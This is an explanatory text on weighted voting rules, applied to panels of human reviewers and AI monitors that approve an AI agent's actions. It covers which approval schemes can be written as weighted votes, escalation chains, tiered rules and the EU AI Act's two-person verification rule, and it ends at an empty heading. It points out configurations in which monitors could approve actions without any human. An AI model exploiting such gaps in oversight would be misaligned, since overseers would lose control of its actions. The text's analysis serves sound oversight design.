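### Why proper and strong rules on four members have weights

The other two parts of the result also follow from the list of seven. Any proper rule on four members can be extended to five by adding a tie-breaker. A group without the tie-breaker can approve exactly when it could under the original rule, and a group with the tie-breaker can approve unless the members outside the group could approve on their own.

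The new rule is decisive because, in any split, the side with the tie-breaker can approve exactly when the other side cannot. Adding an approval still never turns a pass into a fail. If a group can approve without the tie-breaker, the other original members cannot approve on their own, because the old rule is proper, so the group can also approve with the tie-breaker.

The new rule has weights because it is a decisive rule on five members. If we remove the tie-breaker and keep the quota and the other four weights, we get the original rule, so it has weights too. The same proof covers smaller panels, because we can add null members to reach the required size without changing any outcome.

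For a strong rule, we apply the same argument to its dual, which describes who can block an action. The dual of a strong rule is proper, so with four members it has weights. The formula for blocking quotas then gives weights for the strong rule.

With three members, every rule is proper or strong. If a rule is not proper, then some member A can approve alone, and the other two, B and C, can approve together. In every other split, the side that contains A can approve, so at least one side always can and the rule is strong. All rules on three members therefore have weights.

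### All the rules on four members

There are 166 possible approval rules for a committee of four named members. Freixas and colleagues trace this count to Richard Dedekind, who in 1897 counted the rules for up to four members. The 166 rules belong to 28 types, and 25 of these types can be written as weighted votes with a quota.

Many of the four-member types come from three-member rules. If one member can approve alone, the other three matter only when that member refuses. Those three then either follow a three-member rule or can never approve. The three-member rule has weights, and the member who can approve alone gets a weight equal to that rule's quota. There are eight types of three-member rule, and the case where the other three can never approve brings the total to nine.

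If one member has a veto, the others matter only when that member approves. Suppose the others follow a rule with whole-number weights, a quota of *q* and a total weight of *T*. The veto holder can have a weight of *T* − *q* + 1, and the new quota is *T* + 1. For example, adding a veto holder to a two-of-three vote gives [4; 2, 1, 1, 1]. Rules with a veto holder also come in nine types, but the dictator was already counted among the previous nine, so there are 17 types so far.

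Under the remaining rules, no member can approve alone, and any three members can approve because no one has a veto. The rules differ only in which of the six pairs can approve, and any choice of pairs gives a valid rule. If we draw the members as four points and join each approving pair with a line, there are 11 different drawings if we ignore which member is which.

| Approving pairs | Weights |
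|---|---|
| None | [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] |
| AB | [4; 2, 2, 1, 1] |
| AB, AC | [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] |
| AB, AC, AD | [3; 2, 1, 1, 1] |
| AB, AC, BC | [2; 1, 1, 1, 0] |
| AB, AC, AD, BC | [4; 3, 2, 2, 1] |
| All except CD | [3; 2, 2, 1, 1] |
| All six | [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] |
| AB, CD | None exist |
| AC, AD, BC, BD | None exist |
| AB, BC, CD | None exist |

In the last three rows the approving pairs are also the minimal approving groups, because every group of three contains at least one of them. These three types are the only four-member rules without weights:

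- **AB, CD.** Two separate teams of two can each approve an action. AB and CD both approve, while AC and BD both fail.
- **AC, AD, BC, BD.** This is the one-of-each rule, with A and B as the humans and C and D as the monitors. Freixas and colleagues illustrate it with a family that needs one parent and one child to agree on a weekend plan. AC and BD both approve, while AB and CD both fail.
- **AB, BC, CD.** The members stand in a line, like the stages of a review process, and any two neighbours can approve. AB and CD both approve, while AC and BD both fail.

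Each type has one split in which both sides can approve, so it is not proper, and another in which neither can, so it is not strong. Together the two splits certify that the type has no weights, because swapping B and C turns one split into the other. The first two types are also duals of each other, because if either of two teams can approve an action, blocking it takes one member from each team.

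Among the 166 rules on named members, the two-team rule and the one-of-each rule have three versions each, one for each way of dividing four people into two pairs. The line has 12 versions. These 18 rules have no weights, and the other 148 do.

An organisation with four reviewers can therefore quickly check whether a rule has weights. It does if any two groups that can approve an action share a member. Most rules meant to stop harmful actions pass this check, because an organisation seldom wants half the panel to approve something without asking the other half.

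### A proper rule on five members without weights

With five members, the same check is no longer enough. Suppose a software company lets an AI agent publish a new version of its product only if the release manager, at least one of two AI monitors and at least one of two human reviewers all approve. This rule is proper, since every approving group contains the release manager and so no two separate groups can both approve. However, no set of weights and quota can represent the rule.

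The certificate is the same as for the one-of-each rule, with the release manager added to every group. After the exchange, one group has the release manager and both monitors, and the other has the release manager and both humans, so both fail. Giving a new member a veto over a rule without weights always produces a proper rule without weights, since the veto holder can be added to every group in the certificate.

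The dual of the release rule is a strong five-member rule without weights. Under the dual, the release manager alone, both monitors together, or both humans together can stop the release. The tie-breaker construction also turns the release rule into a decisive six-member rule. That rule cannot have weights either, because if it did, removing the tie-breaker would give weights for the release rule.

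### How common weighted rules are

In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) used a computer to check all 7,579 approval rules on five named members. Of these, 3,285 (43%) have weights, as do 1,683 (64%) of the 2,645 proper rules.

| Members | Rules on named members | With weights | Types | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
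| 4 | 166 | 148 | 28 | 25 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 3,285 | 208 | 117 |

More than half of the types of five-member rule have weights, but the share falls below half when members are named and swapping their roles can count as a different rule. This is because weighted rules tend to have more interchangeable members, and swapping those members does not produce a new rule. A weighted type has 28 versions on average, compared with 47 for a type without weights.

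The percentages cover all possible rules, but organisations do not pick their rules at random. Many of the 7,579 rules would look arbitrary to the people working under them. Still, the census shows that rules that cannot be written as weighted votes are common for panels of five, whereas for panels of four they occur only in three specific patterns.

For each rule, Fried also counted how often each member's approval turns a failing group into an approving one, separately for each group size. Many standard measures of voting power depend only on this table of counts. Of the 7,579 rules, 2,524 share their table with at least one other rule, and none of these has weights. Among the proper rules, the 962 that share a table are exactly the 962 without weights.

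Fried conjectures that on panels of every size, no weighted rule shares its table with another rule. This follows from Chow's theorem on counting approving groups. Starting from the fact that the empty group fails, the table gives the number of approving groups with one member, then with two, and so on. Adding these numbers gives the total number of approving groups, and the total and the table together give the number that contain each member. Two rules with the same table therefore have the same total and the same count for each member. By Chow's theorem, if one of them has weights, the two rules are the same.

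### A test by ranking

For panels of up to five members, the fact Elgot already knew, that every ranked rule has weights, gives a test that needs neither certificates nor a linear program: *a rule has weights exactly when any two members can be compared in the influence order.*

Kurz lists 1, 3, 8, 25 and 117 types of ranked rule for one to five members, the same numbers as for weighted rules. Every weighted rule is ranked, so the equal numbers mean that every ranked rule with up to five members is also weighted. Fried's census confirms this for five members. For each of the 7,579 rules, Fried used a linear program to look for weights and separately checked whether a swap between two approving groups could make both fail. The two methods always agreed. Freixas and colleagues note that ranked rules without weights first appear with six members.

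The test takes three steps:

1. List the minimal approving groups.
2. Count how many approving groups contain each member, and put the members in order from the highest count to the lowest.
3. Compare each member with the next one down. Take every minimal approving group that contains the lower member but not the higher one, and replace the lower member with the higher. If all the new groups approve, move on to the next pair. If one of them fails, the rule has no weights.

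If a ranking exists, the counts put the members in the right order, with interchangeable members tied. Comparing neighbours is enough because if A ranks at least as high as B in influence, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. So five members need only four comparisons. Checking minimal groups is enough because any larger approving group contains a minimal one, in which the replacement either works or is not needed.

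**A rule that passes.** A panel decides whether an AI agent may change the settings of a live service. Its members are a security lead, the owner of the service, an engineer, a main monitor and a backup monitor. An action passes if any of these groups approves:

- the lead and the owner;
- the lead, the engineer and the main monitor;
- the lead, the engineer and the backup monitor;
- the owner, the engineer and the main monitor.

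The rule has 13 approving groups. The lead belongs to 11 of them, the owner to 10, the engineer to 9, the main monitor to 8 and the backup monitor to 7. These counts give the order for the comparisons.

| Comparison | Groups with only the lower member | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and owner | Owner, engineer, main monitor | Lead, engineer, main monitor: approves |
| Owner and engineer | Lead, engineer and either monitor | Lead, owner and either monitor: approves |
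| Engineer and main monitor | None | Nothing to check |
| Main and backup monitor | Lead, engineer, backup monitor | Lead, engineer, main monitor: approves |

All four comparisons succeed, so the rule has weights, even though the test does not produce them.

Another panel has two humans and three monitors, and approves an action if both humans or all three monitors do. Each human belongs to 9 of the 11 approving groups and each monitor to 7, so a ranking would have to put the humans first. But if a human replaces one of the monitors in the group of three monitors, the resulting group of one human and two monitors cannot approve an action. The rule therefore has no ranking, and so no weights.

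Gvozdeva and Slinko use this second rule to show that a rule can lack even *rough weights*, which require only that groups above the quota approve and groups below it fail. Groups exactly at the quota may go either way, so the rule needs a separate list for them. The three four-member types without weights all have rough weights, with a weight of 1 for every member and a quota of 2. Groups of three exceed the quota, single members fall short of it, and the list determines which pairs approve.

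Gvozdeva and Slinko prove that every rule on up to four members has rough weights, as does every proper or strong rule on five. The rule under which either both humans or all three monitors can approve is neither proper nor strong, and it has no rough weights. Suppose it had rough weights with a positive quota *q*. Both humans together must weigh at least *q*, so one of them weighs at least *q*/2. The three monitors together must also weigh at least *q*, so the two heaviest weigh at least 2*q*/3. That human and those two monitors would then weigh at least 7*q*/6, which is more than the quota, but that group cannot approve. A quota of zero would force all the weights to be zero, which the definition excludes, and a negative quota would let the empty group approve.

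### How large the weights have to be

The weights for small panels are small whole numbers. Kurz calculated, for every weighted rule on up to nine members, the whole-number weights with the lowest possible total. The largest values on panels of up to five are:

| Members | Largest weight | Largest total | Largest quota | A rule that needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | [1; 1] |
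| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | [2; 1, 1] |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | [3; 2, 1, 1] |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 5 | [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 9 | [9; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1] |

The last rule in the table covers changes to a live service. Comparing groups that approve with groups that fail shows that it needs such large weights. If the weights are whole numbers, an approving group weighs at least 1 more than a failing group, and any members the two groups share cancel out.

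| This group approves | This group fails | So |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, engineer, backup monitor | Lead, engineer | The backup monitor weighs at least 1 |
| Owner, engineer, main monitor | Owner, engineer, backup monitor | The main monitor weighs at least 2 |
| Lead, engineer, backup monitor | Lead, main monitor, backup monitor | The engineer weighs at least 3 |
| Lead, owner | Lead, engineer | The owner weighs at least 4 |
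| Lead, engineer, backup monitor | Owner, engineer, backup monitor | The lead weighs at least 5 |

The lead and the engineer have a combined weight of at least 8 but cannot approve on their own, so the quota is at least 9. Using the lowest possible value for each weight and the quota gives [9; 5, 4, 3, 2, 1]. This expresses the rule because the three heaviest failing groups weigh 8 and the lightest approving groups weigh 9.

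The five members of this panel all have different levels of influence. Béal and colleagues proved that this is impossible on panels of three or four. With five members, it depends on the quota. Lowering the quota from 9 to 8 lets the lead and the engineer approve together. It also makes the owner and the engineer interchangeable, and does the same for the two monitors. The result is the decisive rule [5; 3, 2, 2, 1, 1], which has only three levels.

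Comparing groups by hand works well for one rule. For large numbers of rules, one can add a goal to the linear program from the previous section, namely to make the total weight as small as possible, and allow only whole numbers. Such integer programs are slower to solve, so Kurz mostly avoided them by working with one weight at a time:

1. Find the smallest value that the inequalities allow for one member's weight, with fractions permitted.
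2. Round it up to a whole number, and require the weight to be at least that large from then on.
3. Do the same for the other members, and keep going around until no limit rises any further.
4. Check whether the limits themselves work as weights. If they do, no whole-number weights for the rule have a smaller total.

In committees of up to seven members, each weighted rule has only one set of whole-number weights with the lowest total. Two organisations that reduce the same five-member rule to its smallest weights will therefore get the same numbers, which makes these weights a convenient standard form for comparing rules.

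The limits in the table also allow a brute-force search. A five-member panel needs no weight above 5 and no quota above 9. Listed from largest to smallest, five weights from 0 to 5 can be chosen in 252 ways. Nine possible quotas for each make 2,268 candidates, which include every weighted type on five members. A short program can check them all and either find weights for a rule or show that none exist.

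### Homogeneous rules

Weights are *homogeneous* if every minimal approving group weighs exactly the quota, and a rule is homogeneous if it has such weights. The human-led rule [4; 2, 2, 1, 1] is homogeneous because each of its minimal approving groups weighs 4. All seven decisive rules on five members are also homogeneous.

If all the weights are positive and homogeneous, an auditor can tell from the total alone whether an action that passed needed every approval it received. Every approval was necessary if the total equals the quota, and at least one was unnecessary if the total is higher. With weights that are not homogeneous, a total above the quota does not always mean that an approval was unnecessary. For example, suppose a panel of two humans and two monitors requires at least two approvals, including at least one from a human. Its smallest weights are [3; 2, 2, 1, 1]. If only the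 two humans approve, the total is 4, one more than the quota, but both approvals are necessary.

No other weights can fix this. Every pair of one human and one monitor would have to weigh exactly the quota, so the two humans would weigh the same, and so would the two monitors. The two humans together would also have to weigh exactly the quota, so a human would weigh the same as a monitor. The two monitors together would then reach the quota, but the rule does not let them approve on their own. This rule is the dual of the human-led rule, which is homogeneous, so the dual of a homogeneous rule is not always homogeneous.

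Isbell reports that, for decisive rules, homogeneous weights are unique if the quota is just over half of the total and every minimal approving group wins by exactly one vote. Isbell also reports that no other whole-number weights for the same rule give any member a smaller weight, and that the nonzero weights, in increasing order, grow no faster than the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), where each number after the second is the sum of the previous two. For weighted rules in general, the largest weights needed on panels of one to five members happen to be the same five numbers, but the largest needed with six members is 9, which is more than the next Fibonacci number, 8.

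All weighted rules on up to three members are homogeneous. With four members, 23 of the 25 weighted types are homogeneous, all except [3; 2, 2, 1, 1] and [4; 3, 2, 2, 1]. With five members, 76 of the 117 are. *Fishburn Numbers Count Homogeneous Games* (Joris, 2026) proves a formula for these counts on panels of any size. For one to five members, there are 1, 2, 5, 15 and 53 homogeneous types without null members, the first terms of the Fishburn numbers. Adding these terms up to a given panel size gives the count with null members included, since removing the null members from a homogeneous rule leaves a smaller homogeneous rule.

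The rule for changes to a live service is among the 41 weighted five-member types that are not homogeneous. The lead and the engineer form a minimal approving group with either monitor, so homogeneous weights would have to give the two monitors equal weight. But the owner and the engineer can approve a change with the main monitor and not with the backup, so the main monitor must have more weight.

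## Common approval schemes for AI oversight, tested one by one

Suppose two human reviewers and three AI monitors check the actions of an AI agent. An action needs three approvals, at least one of them from a human. This rule is the weighted vote [7; 3, 3, 2, 2, 2], with a quota of 7 and a weight of 3 for each human and 2 for each monitor. One human and two monitors reach the quota, but the three monitors together have only 6, as do the two humans.

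If the organisation adds a fourth monitor and keeps the rule, the rule cannot be written as a weighted vote. The groups {H1, M1, M2} and {H2, M3, M4} can both approve an action. If the first group trades M1 and M2 for H2, the new groups are {H1, H2} and {M1, M2, M3, M4}. The first fails because it has only two members, and the second fails because it has no human. This trade is therefore a certificate that no weights work.

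An organisation that overlooks this could remove the human check by accident. If the new monitor gets a weight of 2, like the others, and the quota stays at 7, the four monitors have a combined weight of 8 and can approve actions without any human. Raising the quota to 9 keeps a human involved, but an action then needs four approvals, so one human and two monitors are no longer enough.

### Why the fourth monitor makes the difference

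Interchangeable members can have equal weights, so we can call each human's weight *x* and each monitor's weight *y*. One human and two monitors can approve an action but two humans cannot, so *x* + 2*y* is greater than 2*x*, which means a human weighs less than two monitors combined.

One human and two monitors must also outweigh all the monitors together. With three monitors, a human must therefore weigh more than a monitor. Weights of 3 for a human and 2 for a monitor are the smallest whole numbers that meet both requirements. With four monitors, a human would have to weigh more than two monitors, which contradicts the first requirement.

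The same comparison works for a panel of *h* humans and *a* monitors that requires *k* approvals, including at least one from a human. Suppose there are at least two humans. One human and *k* − 1 monitors can approve an action, and this group must outweigh two groups that cannot:

- **Two humans and *k* − 3 monitors.** This group is one approval short, so a human must weigh less than two monitors. Such a group exists only if *k* is at least 3.
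- **All *a* monitors.** This group has no human, so a human must weigh more than *a* − *k* + 1 monitors.

The two requirements contradict each other if *a* − *k* + 1 is at least 2. With two or more humans, the rule therefore has no weights when *k* is between 3 and *a* − 1. For every other value of *k*, weights exist:

| Approvals required | What the rule amounts to | Quota | Weight of a human | Weight of a monitor |
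|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any human can approve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | A human and anyone else | *a* + 1 | *a* | 1 |
| 3 to *a* − 1 | *k* approvals, including a human | None | None | None |
| *a* | *a* approvals, including a human | *aw* + 1 | *w* + 1 | *w* |
| More than *a* | Any *k* members | *k* | 1 | 1 |

In the fourth row, *w* is the smaller of *h* and *a* − 1. In the last row, there are too few monitors to reach *k* without a human, so the condition about humans is redundant.

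A panel with many more monitors than humans is therefore likely to use a rule that cannot be written as a weighted vote. With two humans and ten monitors, the organisation could require anything from 1 to 12 approvals. The seven rules that require 3 to 9 approvals cannot be written as weighted votes.

If the panel has only one human, who holds a veto, the rule can always be written as a weighted vote. With *a* monitors and *k* required approvals, including the human's, each monitor gets a weight of 1, the human gets *a* − *k* + 2, and the quota is *a* + 1. For four monitors and three required approvals, this gives [5; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Adding a second human who can stand in for the first makes the rule easier to staff, but it can no longer be written as a weighted vote.

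### Canada's amendment rule

The Canadian rule for amending the constitution has the same form. With the old census figures that Freixas and colleagues use, it requires seven provinces, including Ontario or Quebec. These two large provinces correspond to the humans and the eight small ones to the monitors. Seven is one less than the number of small provinces, so the rule is just inside the range where no weights work. Any weights would have to make a large province count for both more and less than two small ones.

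If an amendment needed eight provinces, including at least one of the two large ones, the rule could be written as a weighted vote in which each large province has a weight of 3, each small one has a weight of 2, and the quota is 17. Eight small provinces would fall short with 16, as would both large provinces with five small ones.

The description "seven provinces, including Ontario or Quebec" depends on the population figures. Quebec and the six smallest provinces have exactly 50% of the population in that census. If their share were any smaller, those seven provinces could no longer pass an amendment, and the description would be wrong. The certificate from the earlier section would still hold as long as its two original groups each had at least half of the population and the eight small provinces together had less than half.

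### Two humans, or any four approvals

An organisation might want two humans to be able to approve an action without waiting for the monitors, and any four members to be able to approve it when only one human is available. With two humans and three monitors, this rule is [6; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1]. Two humans have a total weight of 6, as do one human and three monitors, so either group meets the quota. One human and two monitors have only 5, so they cannot approve the action.

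With a fourth monitor, this rule can no longer be written as a weighted vote either. The groups {H1, H2} and {M1, M2, M3, M4} can each approve on their own. Exchanging H2 for M1 and M2 gives {H1, M1, M2} and {H2, M3, M4}. Each has only one human and three members in total, so both fail.

This is the first certificate in reverse, because with two humans and four monitors the two rules are duals, meaning that the groups that can block an action under one rule are the groups that can approve it under the other. Under "two humans, or any four approvals", a group can block an action if it has at least three members, including at least one human. If a smaller group refused, at least four members could still approve, and if only monitors refused, both humans could still approve.

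With three monitors on the panel, a rule of "any four approvals" guarantees that at least one human approves. A fourth monitor removes that guarantee, because the four monitors can then approve an action without any human. If the organisation wants the guarantee, the rule has to require a human approval explicitly.

If the number of approvals is lowered from four to three, the rule can be written as a weighted vote. "Two humans, or any three approvals" works with a weight of 3 for each human, 2 for each monitor and a quota of 6, however many humans and monitors there are. Three monitors can then approve without a human. In general, with at least two humans, "two humans, or any *k* approvals" cannot be written as a weighted vote if and only if *k* is at least 4 and there are at least *k* monitors.

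The rule "two humans, or any three monitors" cannot be written as a weighted vote, unlike "two humans, or any three approvals", which also lets one human and two monitors approve. Under the first rule, the groups {H1, H2} and {M1, M2, M3} can approve. Exchanging H2 for M1 gives {H1, M1} and {H2, M2, M3}, which both fail even though the two groups' combined weight is unchanged. An organisation should therefore state whether a human's approval can take the place of a monitor's.

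### Rules with tiers

Both schemes are examples of a *tiered rule*, which divides the members into tiers by seniority and sets a minimum number of approvals for the top tier, another for the top two tiers together, and so on. The minimum usually rises as more tiers are included. Some tiered rules require every minimum to be met, while others require only one.

"Three approvals, at least one from a human" requires both of its conditions to be met, with minimums of one human and three members overall. "Two humans, or any four approvals" requires only one of its conditions to be met, with minimums of two humans and four members overall. An approval always stands if a higher-tier member replaces a lower-tier one, so every tiered rule is ranked. This is why the certificates above use trades of one human for two monitors instead of one-for-one swaps.

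Cryptographers introduced these rules to control who can recover a shared secret. Gustavus Simmons studied the version in which meeting any one condition is enough in the late 1980s, and Tamir Tassa studied the version in which all conditions must be met in 2007. *Roughly Weighted Hierarchical Simple Games* (Hameed and Slinko, 2012) illustrates the first version with a large bank transfer. Two vice-presidents, three senior tellers, or one vice-president and two senior tellers can authorise it.

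Amos Beimel, Tassa and Enav Weinreb worked out in 2008 which rules of the first version have weights, using the theory of matroids, an abstract version of linear independence. Gvozdeva and colleagues later proved the result directly with trading transforms and extended it to the second version. Their theorem can be applied in three steps:

1. **Merge tiers that have the same influence.** Two neighbouring tiers may turn out to be interchangeable even though the rule lists them separately.
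2. **Set aside the members with extreme influence.** These are null members, whose verdicts never matter, and the top tier if all its members have a veto or if each of them can approve alone.
3. **Look at the tiers that remain.** With one tier, the rule has weights. With two tiers, it has weights exactly when the two minimums differ by one, or when removing one member of the lower tier would make one of the two conditions redundant. With three or more tiers, it has no weights.

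For "three approvals, at least one from a human", the minimums are one human approval and three approvals in total, so they differ by two. With only two monitors, any three approvals would include a human, so the condition about humans would be redundant. The rule can therefore be written as a weighted vote with three monitors but not with four. The same is true of "two humans, or any four approvals". With two monitors, any four approvals would include both humans, so the condition about four approvals would be redundant.

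The bank's minimums of two and three differ by only one, so its rule has weights no matter how many people the bank employs. Gvozdeva and colleagues show that such a rule cannot have a certificate. Every approving group has at least two members, and every failing group has at most two, because any three members can approve. The two lists in a certificate contain the same total number of members, so every group in them would have exactly two. The only approving groups of two are pairs of vice-presidents, so the failing groups would also be pairs of vice-presidents, which is impossible because any such pair can approve. One suitable set of weights is 3 for a vice-president and 2 for a senior teller, with a quota of 6.

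Having three active tiers rules out weights even if each minimum is only one higher than the last. Take two humans, two advanced monitors A1 and A2, and two basic monitors B1 and B2. Any one of these conditions is enough to approve an action:

- two humans approve;
- three members approve, all of them humans or advanced monitors;
- any four members approve.

The groups {H1, H2} and {A1, A2, B1, B2} can each approve. Swapping H2 with A1 and B1 gives {H1, A1, B1} and {H2, A2, B2}. Each new group has one human, two members from the top two tiers and three members in total, so each falls one short of every condition.

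The following test shows whether a ranked rule is a tiered rule in which all the conditions must hold. Call an approving group *barely sufficient* if it fails whenever it loses a member or replaces one with a lower-ranked member from outside the group. Gvozdeva and colleagues prove that a ranked rule is of this kind exactly when all its barely sufficient groups match in how many members they have from each class. In the Canadian rule, these groups all have one large province and six small ones. The test is useful when an organisation has written its rule as a long list of approving groups instead of a few conditions.

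Slightly more rules can be written with rough weights, which leave some ties to be decided separately. For "three approvals, at least one from a human" with two humans and four monitors, each human can have weight 2 and each monitor weight 1, with a quota of 4. Any group with a total weight above 4 can approve, and any group below 4 cannot. Among groups at exactly 4, one human with two monitors can approve, but two humans alone or four monitors alone cannot.

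With a fifth monitor, even rough weights are impossible. Hameed and Slinko prove that if a rule has rough weights, its interchangeable members can also be given equal rough weights. Two humans alone can't approve, and neither can five monitors alone, so each human can weigh at most half the quota and each monitor at most a fifth. One human and two monitors would then weigh at most nine tenths of the quota, which is too little for a group that must be able to approve.

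### Vetoes and members who can approve alone

A scheme that gives one or more members a veto and also requires a certain number of approvals from the others can always be written as a weighted vote. Suppose *v* members have a veto and at least *t* of the other *n* members must approve. Each of the others can have a weight of 1 and each veto holder a weight of *n* − *t* + 1, with a quota of *v*(*n* − *t* + 1) + *t*. If one veto holder refuses and everyone else approves, the total is 1 short of the quota. The UN Security Council's rule has this form, with *v* = 5, *n* = 10 and *t* = 4.

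A weighted vote can also include a human who can approve alone. If any three of four monitors can also approve an action, the rule is [3; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1]. Several humans can have this power if each has a weight equal to the quota. Its effect on safety is very different from a veto's, because it makes the panel depend on one person's judgement, whereas a veto protects against a mistake by everyone else.

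As with the four-member rules, neither kind of member affects whether the rest of the rule can be written as a weighted vote, so an organisation can set both kinds aside and test what remains.

### Majorities in two separate panels

Some organisations may prefer to keep humans and monitors on separate panels and require a majority from each. With three humans and three monitors, an action needs at least two approvals from each panel. Both {H1, H2, M1, M2} and {H2, H3, M2, M3} can approve. Swapping H1 from the first group with M3 from the second gives {H2, M1, M2, M3}, which has only one human, and {H1, H2, H3, M2}, which has only one monitor. Neither can approve, so this rule can't be written as a weighted vote with a quota.

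This certificate is a one-for-one swap, so the rule is not even ranked. The one-of-each rule is the smallest example of this.

The same exchange works whenever neither panel has to be unanimous. Suppose *i* of the humans and *j* of the monitors must approve. Two approving groups with exactly these numbers can trade members so that one has *i* + 1 humans and *j* − 1 monitors, and the other has *i* − 1 humans and *j* + 1 monitors. This requires each panel to have at least one more member than the number who must approve. If one panel must be unanimous, each of its members has a veto and the rule can be written with weights. For example, a majority of two monitors means both, so a rule requiring that majority and two of three humans can be written as [6; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1], with the monitors listed first.

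If approval by either panel is enough, the rule can be written as a weighted vote only when at least one panel needs just one approval. When one human is enough, each monitor gets a weight of 1, and each human gets a weight equal to the quota, which is the number of monitor approvals needed. The same method works with the roles reversed when one monitor is enough. If each panel needs at least two approvals, no weights exist, because swapping one human for one monitor between a group of just enough humans and a group of just enough monitors leaves both groups one approval short without changing their combined weight.

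Legislatures with two chambers also require a majority in each. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou, 2024) lists the United States federal system among real voting procedures that cannot be written as weighted votes.

### Approvals from two model providers

Monitors built on the same model may share a blind spot, so an organisation might require approvals from monitors that use models from at least two providers. With two monitors from provider A and two from provider B, this is the one-of-each rule with providers in place of humans and monitors, so it cannot be written as a weighted vote. This remains true if a third provider is added, because the groups {A1, B1} and {A2, B2} can still approve, and {A1, A2} and {B1, B2} still cannot.

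A rule that requires approval from monitors from at least two providers can be written as a weighted vote exactly when at most one provider supplies more than one monitor. For example, if provider A supplies three monitors and providers B and C supply one each, A's monitors can each have a weight of 1 and B's and C's monitors a weight of 3, with a quota of 4. Any two monitors from different providers then have a combined weight of at least 4, while A's three monitors together have a weight of only 3.

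The monitors from B and C have higher weights only to compensate for the number of monitors from A, not because the organisation trusts them three times as much. If the organisation adds two more of A's monitors, B's and C's weights have to rise to 5 and the quota to 6, even though nobody has changed their opinion of any monitor.

Requiring more approvals can also guarantee that two providers are involved. If two providers each supply two monitors, any three approvals include at least one from each provider. This three-of-four rule can be written as a weighted vote by giving each monitor a weight of 1 and setting the quota at 3. However, one approval from each provider is no longer enough.

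### Escalation when two monitors disagree

A panel can save human time by following its two monitors when they agree and asking a human to decide only when they disagree. An action then passes exactly when at least two of the three approve, which is the weighted vote [2; 1, 1, 1]. The panel can skip the human's verdict when the monitors agree because it could not change the outcome.

The human is interchangeable with each monitor under this rule, despite having the last word in every disputed case. Two monitors that make the same mistake can approve a harmful action without the human ever seeing it. Small changes to the conditions for escalation give the human a very different position:

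| When the human decides | Weights, with the human first | The human's position |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the monitors disagree | [2; 1, 1, 1] | Interchangeable with a monitor |
| Unless both monitors approve | [2; 2, 1, 1] | Can approve alone |
| Unless both monitors refuse | [3; 2, 1, 1] | Has a veto |

The third version is the safest of these for high-risk actions, because no action goes ahead without the human's approval. It also requires the most human work if the monitors approve most actions.

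The first stage can include more monitors. Suppose *m* monitors approve or refuse a request if they all agree, and a human decides if they don't. The human can have a weight of *m* − 1 and each monitor a weight of 1, with a quota of *m*. With three monitors, this is [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], the same rule as for the panel with a lead reviewer.

Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou study longer chains of this kind. Under their *sequential unanimity rules*, groups vote one after another until all members of a group agree. The last group has only one member, so the process always ends with a decision. In their example, seven professors choose between two job candidates. If the two full professors agree, their choice is final. Otherwise the question goes to the two associate professors, then to two assistant professors and finally to the remaining assistant professor. The outcome is the same as in a weighted vote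 with weights 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 8.

Athanasoglou and Bonkoungou prove that these chains, in which the same member may appear in several groups, produce exactly the decisive rules. An escalation chain with up to five members can therefore always be written as a weighted vote. Suppose two fast monitors decide first, two slower and more capable monitors decide if the fast ones disagree, and a human decides if the slower ones disagree too. This is [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1], with the fast monitors' weights listed first. The human and the more capable monitors are interchangeable, and each has less influence than a fast monitor. An organisation that puts its cheapest monitors first in a chain like this gives them more influence than the human.

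Even a simple six-member chain can be impossible to write as a weighted vote. Suppose three monitors, M1 to M3, decide if they are unanimous. If not, two on-call engineers, E1 and E2, decide if they agree, and otherwise a security lead decides. {M1, M2, M3} can approve because the monitors are unanimous, and {M1, E1, E2} can approve because the monitors disagree and the engineers agree. Swapping M3 and E1 gives {M1, M2, E1} and {M1, M3, E2}. Neither can approve, because the monitors disagree, the engineers disagree and the security lead refuses. The swap doesn't change the two groups' combined weight, so no weights and quota can let both original groups approve and make both new ones fail.

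### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets an approval rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026. The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

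The rule does not yet apply to these systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the rule's start date to 2 December 2027, and the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same date. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

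If an organisation has *n* qualified people, the article requires approval by any two of them, which is the *2-of-n* rule. With exactly two people, each has a veto. The AI system can also be counted as a member with a veto, since without its identification there is nothing to confirm. With three qualified people, the rule is then [4; 2, 1, 1, 1], with the AI system listed first. The system and one person have a combined weight of only 3, so approval still requires two people.

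Weights cannot express the word "separately", because two approvals add up to the same total even if the second person copied the first. The organisation has to ensure independence through the way it collects the verdicts. Under Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from one or more entities and may include the person who operates the system.

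The article sets a minimum, so an organisation can add requirements, and the resulting rule may not be a weighted vote. Suppose three qualified people and three AI monitors review each identification, and the organisation requires four approvals, including two from humans. This rule can be written as [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2]. If the organisation adds a fourth monitor, no weights can represent the rule. The groups {H1, H2, M1, M2} and {H1, H3, M3, M4} can both approve, but exchanging H3 for M1 and M2 gives {H1, H2, H3}, which has only three members, and {H1, M1, M2, M3, M4}, which has only one human, so neither can approve.

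### Release decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

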